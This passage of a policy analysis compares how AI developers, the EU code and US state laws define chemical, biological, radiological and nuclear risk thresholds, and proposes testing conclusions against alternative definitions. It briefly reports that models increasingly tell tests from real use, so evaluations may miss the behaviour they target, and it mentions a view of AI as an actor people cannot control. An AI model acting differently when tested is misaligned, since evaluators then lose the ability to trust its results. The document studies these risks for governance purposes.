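|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemical, biological | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None stated | Known | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Chemical, biological | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
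| OpenAI, High | Chemical, biological | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known | None in the threshold. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. |
| OpenAI, Critical | Chemical, biological | Experts, or a model working without people | None stated | Novel, or for a model working alone, a regulated biological agent too | "Highly dangerous", for help to experts |
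| Google, critical level | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Either | "Severe", with no figure |
| Google, tracked level | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Either | "Significant but not severe" |
| EU Code of Practice | All four | Malicious actors, and people who cause accidents | None stated | Either | No figure |
| California, SB 53 | All four | Anyone | Ignores information that is public elsewhere in similar form | Either | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
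| New York, RAISE Act as amended | All four | Anyone | As in California | Either | As in California. The first version set the line at 100 people. |

California's SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both use the word "catastrophic", but for very different sizes of harm. SB 53's definition starts at 51 dead or injured people, while Anthropic's upper threshold requires something like a pandemic that killed millions. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic explains that it means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. So when Anthropic reports that a model poses little catastrophic risk, readers need to know which document the statement comes from.

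### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help a fairly ordinary person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use an existing chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons. The main barrier to developing them is a shortage of specialists, and Anthropic estimates that the world has perhaps a few hundred. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of those specialists at every stage from designing an agent to deploying it.

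CB-1 and CB-2 replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, CBRN-3 concerned the same kind of user as CB-1, but it covered all four weapon types and did not require the weapon to be catastrophic. CBRN-4, which Anthropic (2026) dates to March 2025, was for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. That help could involve existing processes as well as new designs. A model that halved the time a government needed to produce an old nerve agent might have reached CBRN-4, but it would not reach CB-2, because the weapon is not new.

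Anthropic has already changed CB-2 once. The first wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026 the company switched to the test about replacing a world-leading specialist. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic regards this as a clarification and not a change of substance. That seems to understate the change. A model that could not replace a world-leading specialist can still give a team a great deal of help, and a strict reader of the old wording might have counted that help as meeting the threshold.

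### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI also sets one level for novices and known weapons, and a higher one for experts and new weapons. A model reaches the lower level, High, in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so small gains from one model to the next add up.

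A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. The chatbot among the test cases could reach Critical only by the first route, while the same model with tools could reach it by either.

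OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even if a laboratory trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, two honest people could disagree about whether the model is High.

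### Why some weapon types have no threshold

OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities among its "tracked" categories, which have thresholds and safeguards. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research categories, which it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical level. Anthropic's current policy has no nuclear or radiological threshold either. It lists weapons development among the fields in which fully automated research would be dangerous, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that heading.

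Developers have given a few reasons for this.

The best-known obstacle is classified knowledge. In the 2024 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its o1 model, OpenAI explained that it had tested nuclear and radiological knowledge without any classified information, so it had not assessed the actual steps of building a weapon. OpenAI thought a fuller assessment would need the US Department of Energy. According to Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, the department's nuclear security agency ran the tests and shared only general results with the company, which did not publish them.

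A company may also prioritize the largest danger. According to the same card, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out a more formal filter with five criteria. A tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The risk from a nuclear weapon is clearly severe, but a company without security clearance can hardly measure how much a model would help someone build one. The shortage of fissile material also makes a large new risk less plausible.

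Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a test, and sometimes not to run one in-house, but it is a weak reason to have no threshold, since Google and two American states name all four weapon types without revealing anything secret. The argument is weakest for radiological devices, because much less about them is secret. Two of these three companies have no threshold for radiological devices, even though Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for that weapon type.

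### A weapon that could kill 30 people

Suppose testers find that a model gives a trained chemist significant help towards making a known chemical weapon that could kill 30 people. Few chemical plots have done that much harm, so most people would expect the finding to meet someone's threshold for action.

| Trigger | Does it fire? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Probably not | "Catastrophic damages". The chemist may also have more than a "basic" background. |
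| Anthropic, CB-2 | No | "Novel", and the comparison with COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, High | Not on this finding alone | "Novice" |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | "Novel" |
| Google, critical level | Probably not | "Severe scale" |
| Google, tracked level | Probably | "Significant but not severe" |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a risk to assess | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
| California and New York | Only if more than 20 others would be seriously injured | "Or serious injury" |

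OpenAI's High threshold sets no minimum number of deaths. The case does not meet the threshold because the person who got the help was a trained chemist, and the same help may be no use to a novice. OpenAI would have to run a second test, with novices, to find out.

Google's thresholds depend on the attacker's resources, not their training, so a chemist with little money qualifies. An attack that kills thirty people fits the tracked level almost perfectly. It might also reach the critical level, because Google measures that level by "additional expected harm", which could be read as the total across attacks. If the model made a hundred such attacks likely, the expected deaths would come to 3,000. The framework doesn't specify whether "severe" applies to one attack or to the total.

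California and New York also count the injured, which changes the result. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo killed far fewer than 30 people but severely injured about 50, so the combined total would exceed the threshold of 50. A chemical weapon able to kill 30 would usually exceed it too. The chemist's training is no obstacle, because the law refers to "expert-level assistance" and help that a trained chemist finds significant probably qualifies. The developer's best defence would be that the same information is already public.

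The EU answer is less significant than it looks. Developers who follow the Code have to assess CBRN risk for every model it covers, so the finding does not trigger any action. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends on tiers that each developer defines for itself. A company could properly use its own thresholds as those tiers, and decisions under the broadest definition in the table would then depend on the narrow ones again.

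### What happens when a trigger fires

A developer may still release a model that has reached a level that triggers action. Google will do so for a model at one of its misuse levels if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. One factor it may consider is whether a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. Helen King of Google DeepMind said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model at the critical level without appropriate mitigations, and in July 2026 no model had reached that level.

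Anthropic used to commit to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-1 it will keep filters, controls on trusted users, tests of attempts to get round the filters, and protection against theft of the model. At CB-2 it will extend those protections to more kinds of use and share its findings on the most worrying pathways with policymakers. It also recommends that the industry adopt security against much stronger attackers at CB-2, but doesn't promise to do so itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

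The definitions in the state laws instead specify which risks large developers must assess and report on, and leave the choice of safeguards mostly to the developer.

### Acting because nobody can rule it out

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway. In this kind of precautionary classification, a developer acts as if a model has reached a level because it cannot show that the model has not.

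Shortly before, OpenAI had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its next models to reach the High capability level. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile when

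*p* × *H* > *C*

If a disaster would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, a developer should act when its probability is above 2%. Waiting for proof would mean waiting until the probability is near 100%, which makes sense only if the safeguards cost about as much as the disaster.

However, these safeguards use extra computing and block legitimate scientists. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original filters were blocking a lot of harmless biology.

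Later tests sometimes show that a precaution was right. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model, in cybersecurity rather than weapons. Less than a month later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. There was no such quick confirmation for ChatGPT agent.

Analysts should therefore not treat "High" as a measurement, because it can be a precaution. OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High but did not find that it could help novices make biological weapons. A count of models classed as High over time therefore mixes findings with precautions. The label can also reflect the quality of the tests. A developer with vague tests can rule out very little, so if it is cautious, it will classify more of its models as dangerous than a developer with good tests and identical models.

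Anthropic's summary page *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, since it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, but had not crossed CB-2. In September 2026 Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. The two verdicts used different definitions of CB-2, because Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May, after it had evaluated Mythos Preview. A model that has not crossed CB-2 could still save experts months of work on a weapon that already exists.

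### Narrow triggers and broad ones

The case for narrow triggers is that people can check them. CB-2 specifies a team, a budget, a comparison year and a size of disaster. It is still hard to test, because nobody can ethically run the experiment, but experts who disagree about a model at least know what they disagree about. The EU category is much less specific. Almost any capable model lowers some barrier for some malicious actor, and a trigger that applies to every model cannot help anyone decide which to restrict.

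Google's levels are broad in a different way, because they depend on "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe, so an outsider cannot repeat Google's judgement. The assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked level but finds that the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

The case for broad triggers rests on trained people, such as chemists, who might use AI to make known weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one risk level for beginners with known weapons and another for experts with new ones, but neither has a level for trained people with known weapons. This gap matters if, as Bajema and Zarka's experts thought, skilled people gain the most from AI. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used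 its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A company can block such users regardless of its thresholds, but the thresholds determine what it tests for before release.

One reply is that small attacks matter less. The critique of OpenAI's framework argues a version of this, that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before anything larger, and that a company can then withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. That may be true of such models, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. The argument also relies on harm to the first victims as the warning.

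Google's arrangement is probably the best so far, despite its vagueness. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels so that the strictest rules would apply only to the worst threats. In April 2026 it added a tracked level below them, with lighter requirements, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company must therefore look for a broad range of threats but take expensive measures only for a narrow set of them. Anthropic and OpenAI could get most of the benefit by adding one threshold each, for significant help to trained people with known weapons of any of the four types. They would have to put a number on "significant", and 30 deaths would be a reasonable starting point.

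## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the definitions

An analyst who counts an attack as significant if it could kill 30 people could reasonably have chosen 20 or 50. A reader who would have chosen differently needs to know whether the conclusion still holds. Modellers use sensitivity analysis for this problem, changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation to see whether the answer changes. Analysts can test definitions the same way, even when there is nothing to calculate.

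### The procedure

1. Write the conclusion as one sentence that could be true or false.
2. List the definitions that the sentence depends on, and find at least one alternative for each.
3. Change one definition at a time, leave the others alone, and check whether the sentence is still true.
4. Change the definitions two at a time.
5. Publish the conclusion together with the changes that reverse it.

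A recommendation such as "Test frontier models before release" is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false. Someone who gives that advice might believe that testing is enough to deal with the danger, or only that testing is worth doing. If a critic attacks the stronger claim and a supporter defends the weaker one, they may not actually disagree.

The alternative definitions should come from a law, a company's policy or a published study. Otherwise anyone can make a conclusion fail the test by choosing an unreasonable definition, such as one that counts pocket calculators as AI.

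### One recommendation in 18 versions

The advice to test frontier models depends on which AI systems, which risks and which actors' abilities the analyst considers. Testing here means that a developer checks whether a model helps people make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and adds safeguards or withholds the model if it does. Two AI scopes, three risk scopes and three actors give 18 combinations.

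Testing is "sufficient" in a cell if it would address all the main ways AI adds to the risk there. It is "helpful" if it would address part of the main danger, and "irrelevant" if it would address none of it.

| AI covered | Risk covered | Novice | Skilled group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models only | Biological | Sufficient | Helpful | Helpful |
| General-purpose models only | Chemical and biological | Sufficient | Helpful | Helpful |
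| General-purpose models only | All types, with nuclear command | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Specialised tools included | Biological | Sufficient | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Specialised tools included | Chemical and biological | Sufficient | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Specialised tools included | All types, with nuclear command | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant |

Including specialised tools does not change the grade, as long as the developer tests the model with those tools connected. Novices get most of AI's help through general-purpose models, and few of them could run a protein model without an agent to operate it. Adding chemical weapons does not change the grade either, as long as the developer runs a separate chemical test. The grade drops when the scope widens to all types, because a company without security clearance cannot properly test a model's nuclear knowledge, and a weapons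 test would not detect whether a novice could use AI to fake reports of an attack during a crisis.

All four "sufficient" grades assume that only frontier models have the dangerous abilities. Once a small open-weight model has them too, testing only frontier models will miss it, and the four grades drop to "helpful". An analyst who publishes such a grid should therefore put a date on it.

Testing is helpful against skilled groups in every case. It can show whether a model would guide trained scientists through work outside their own field. But these groups can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or run specialised tools themselves, and Bengio and colleagues report that few of those tools have any safeguards.

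The column for states is the hardest to grade. A government with no AI developers of its own may depend on foreign models, and a worrying test result gives the developer a reason to protect its model from theft. Testing is therefore helpful when the scope is general-purpose models and chemical or biological weapons. If the scope includes specialised tools, a state laboratory probably gains most from design tools that it trains on its own data, and no release test covers those tools. An analyst who thinks general-purpose models help state scientists just as much would change "irrelevant" to "helpful" in two cells.

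The main danger in nuclear command is a false warning or a rushed decision, and testing whether a model helps people make weapons addresses neither. But if a defence ministry plans to use a released model as a planning assistant, testing it in simulated crises with deadlines might address these dangers by showing how it behaves under pressure. Testing would then be helpful in the general-purpose cell.

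Suppose the analyst starts from the top left of the grid, with general-purpose models, biological weapons and novices. None of the five ways to change one definition reverses the claim that testing is worth doing. Two of the eight ways to change two definitions do reverse it, by pairing states with either nuclear command or specialised tools. An analyst who tried only the single changes would wrongly report that the claim holds under every combination of definitions in the grid.

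The claim that testing is enough depends much more on the definitions. Three of the five single changes reverse it: widening the risk to include nuclear command, moving to skilled groups, and moving to states. The result to publish is that testing frontier models is worthwhile against novices and skilled groups under every definition in the grid, but is enough only against novices and only for chemical and biological weapons.

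Testing is at least helpful in 14 of the 18 cells, but the number of cells doesn't measure risk. The other four include nuclear command, where an error could kill more people than everything else in the grid combined.

### What the Federation of American Scientists adds

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, sorts opinion about AI into three views. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the dangers are fraud, premature use and distracted policymakers. On the "normal technology" view, AI resembles electricity, and the dangers come from fallible institutions adopting it and from abilities spreading to more people. On the "autonomous power" view, AI may become an actor that people cannot control.

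Each view gives a different reason to test frontier models. Someone who thinks AI is a mirage might want to expose inflated claims, whereas someone who expects autonomous power would want warning of a loss of control. The autonomous-power view would also add a fourth column to the grid, in which the AI system itself is the actor. Testing before release could help there but would not be enough, because the system might cause harm during development. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss the behaviour it was designed to detect.

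The Federation analyses risk with a formula common in national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be defined as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is intent × capability, vulnerability is the weaknesses that let a threat succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. Under this definition, testing frontier models addresses little of the problem, because it mainly limits capability. Vaccinating a population would reduce its vulnerability to a disease, and better hospitals would reduce the consequence of an outbreak, whatever AI the attacker had used.

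The Federation of American Scientists warns against taking the formula literally, because the factors affect one another. Suppose eight out of ten would-be attackers rely on a company's chatbot, and new filters block all eight. Simply multiplying the factors gives an 80% reduction in risk, but the reduction is only 40% if half of the eight switch to an equally helpful open-weight model.

The Federation also gives policymakers five questions to ask about any proposal. Applied to frontier testing, they could have these answers.

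| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what is the relevant actor? | A person using AI |
| What evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on? | Knowledge tests, trials with novices, and products such as medicines that companies test before sale |
| What kind of risk is it about? | Deliberate misuse |
| What evidence would challenge it? | A trial in which small open-weight models help novices as much as frontier models do |
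| Will that evidence arrive in time? | Doubtful, because a careful trial takes many weeks and new models appear in the meantime |

A grid shows which definitions matter today. An analyst also needs to ask about timing, because the grid doesn't show whether anyone will be able to correct a mistake before it is too late.

### Four published analyses compared

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) has a much narrower subject. It assesses what AI tools trained on biological data add to the ability to cause harm, but it defines AI in roughly the words of the American statute, which cover far more than biology. Readers therefore can't tell from a broad definition alone what a study examined.

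The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. Tools might be able to model some features relevant to making an existing pathogen more dangerous, but they lacked enough data. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

| Analysis | AI covered | Risks covered | Actors | Date of evidence | Main conclusion |
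|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | General-purpose frontier systems | Biological, nuclear, cyber and military | States, groups, companies and possibly AI itself | To May 2026 | AI can affect threat, vulnerability and consequence at once, so governments need several layers of defence |
| Hersman and colleagues | AI in general | All four weapon types | States and others | To April 2026 | AI could help both defenders and attackers, and research should establish how |
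| National Academies | Biological AI tools | Biological, mainly threats on the scale of an epidemic | None in particular | To early 2025 | Tools help most with design, and physical production remains a barrier |
| Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI, including some biology tools | Biological and chemical, among many other AI risks | Mainly novices, in the weapons findings | Before December 2025 | Concern about biological misuse has grown, but it is hard to say how far material barriers still hold |

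These four analyses cannot be counted as independent answers to the same question. Hersman and colleagues drew up a research agenda from five workshops, so citing their paper as evidence that AI has raised the risk would misuse it. The Federation cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so where the two agree, the Federation is partly repeating the report.

The Federation's stated scope is also narrower than its examples, which include drones in Ukraine and automated share trading. Few of these systems are general-purpose frontier models, so the examples show how software can fail under pressure but are weak evidence about frontier models.

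Different definitions can put models from the same family in different categories. The National Academies treat AlphaFold as a biological tool, while Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI.

### Disagreements that disappear

An analyst can check whether two studies disagree by restating each conclusion to specify the AI system, task, actor, size of harm and date it covers. If both restated conclusions could be true together, the dispute was about scope.

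Two publications from 2025 address different questions, though they appear to conflict. The National Academies' news release, Fuller's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025), led with the benefits of AI, whereas Brent and McKelvey's title states that foundation models increase the risk of biological weapons. The National Academies committee asked whether specialised tools could design new threats, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether language models could guide a person towards a known one. Specialised tools could be unable to design a new virus even if a chatbot can explain how to work with a known one.

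Another apparent conflict comes from different thresholds for harm. The National Academies asked the committee to study transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. Its finding on toxins is fairly reassuring by that standard, but a "local" attack could still be a catastrophe under California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It may therefore be right to cite the committee both to calm fears of a pandemic and to warn about toxins.

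Differences in date are harder to remove, because rewording old evidence doesn't update it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes an international expert consensus that frontier AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. This sounds very different from the committee's 2025 view but does not directly contradict it, because the experts were considering frontier AI more generally and the technology had advanced. Somebody would have to repeat the committee's assessment with current tools to find out how much of the difference is due to progress.

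### Disagreements that remain

The most important factual dispute is how much the physical work still holds people back. The National Academies found that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to produce what they design. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers events up to September 2026, explains that people have to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated design before they know whether it works.

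Both sides accept that this step exists, but Brent and McKelvey think a language model can already guide a motivated person through much of it. That disagreement can remain even when both sides define the weapon and the novice in the same way. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle it, even for the models of 2025. A trial with current models, large enough to detect a modest effect, would do more to settle it than any further work on definitions.

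People also disagree about how much evidence is enough. The National Academies committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. If somebody collects a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for models that learn a dangerous ability from it, and if one appears, they should assess the risk and respond. This gives early warning without restricting research that may never become dangerous. Brent and McKelvey support better tests but think broader measures may still be necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

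That dispute depends partly on how people weigh a delayed vaccine against a missed warning, so two people could accept every definition and test result and still disagree. The Federation's three views leave a similar dispute about how fast AI will advance and whether it could become an actor itself, and no current test can settle it.

### Four errors of scope

Analysts often report evidence about biology as a finding about "CBRN". A paper's title may name all four weapon types when its methods section lists only virology tests. Labels can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's CBRN-3 label covered all four types, although the company ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4. Readers can find the mismatch in a few minutes by counting the tests for each weapon type.

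The mistake of applying a chatbot result to agents is harder to spot, because the chatbot and the agent may run on a model with the same name. A careful study lists the tools and permissions that the model had. If the list is missing, the reader should assume that the result applies only to the simplest version of the system. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a model with low test scores can still pose risks that appear only when developers connect it to tools. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people asked models for advice and then did the work themselves, so the result is poor evidence about an agent that could plan experiments and operate equipment.

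Reporting a model's ability as the likelihood of an attack usually involves two mistakes. The first is to treat a test score as proof of practical ability. A model that does well on the American law school entrance test has not shown that it can practise law, and, as the Federation notes, a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone do harmful work. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The second mistake is to forget that an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out. This error often appears as a change of verb, from "can" in the results to "will" in the summary.

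When a study gives its own date but not the dates of the models it tested, readers can mistake results about old models for results about current ones. Citations make this more likely. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, the Federation cited them in May 2026, and an article that cited the Federation in November could present year-old evidence as new. Analysts can avoid this by tracing the claim back to the experiment and recording which models the researchers used.

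Relying on old models usually leads a study to understate the danger, while treating ability as likelihood leads it to overstate the danger. A study that makes both errors may reach a plausible figure by luck, and correcting only one of them would then make its conclusion worse.

### The cost of delay

A policymaker could object that analysts can always find another definition to vary, and that AI will keep advancing while they do. Companies that dislike a rule could encourage this, since each new definition is a reason for another consultation. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

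The best reply is to first adopt the policies that remain worthwhile under many definitions. Frontier testing is worthwhile for novices and skilled groups in all 12 of their cells, so a government worried about those actors can require it now and debate specialised tools later. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another good candidate because it checks the order rather than the software, and so doesn't depend on a definition of AI. However, the National Academies committee wants more research to make screening effective.

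The Federation of American Scientists found some measures that people with different views of AI could all support, including better testing, more openness about what systems can do, and government staff who understand them. In a briefing for policymakers, it also recommends tracking a few early signs of change and tying each one to a decision. That would limit the argument over definitions, because a government could decide in advance what would make it reconsider a rule.

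However, policies that everyone accepts may be weak. People with opposing views can easily agree to collect more information, but they may dispute the measures that would prevent the most harm. Adopting the agreed measures first also leaves other dangers unaddressed. For example, frontier testing does not address risks in nuclear command, so governments need to work on those risks at the same time, without waiting for agreement on how to define a frontier model.

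The procedure need not take long, because a team has only 18 cells to grade and can stop once further changes no longer affect the decision.

### A model scope statement

A study of frontier testing could publish its scope and the result of the procedure in one short passage:

The study covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and released by 30 September 2026, both alone and connected to search and biological design tools. It considers attacks by novices or small groups of trained scientists that use biological or chemical weapons, including toxins, and could kill at least 30 people. It excludes states, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI in nuclear command. It compares the help AI gives with the help from internet search alone. Its written tests used models from 2026, but its laboratory evidence comes from models of mid-2025. The study concludes that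 developers should test these models before release, and this conclusion also holds if the scope includes specialised tools. Testing would be enough only against novices, and only while smaller models lack the same abilities. It would do little about states that use their own specialised tools, and nothing about false warnings in nuclear command.
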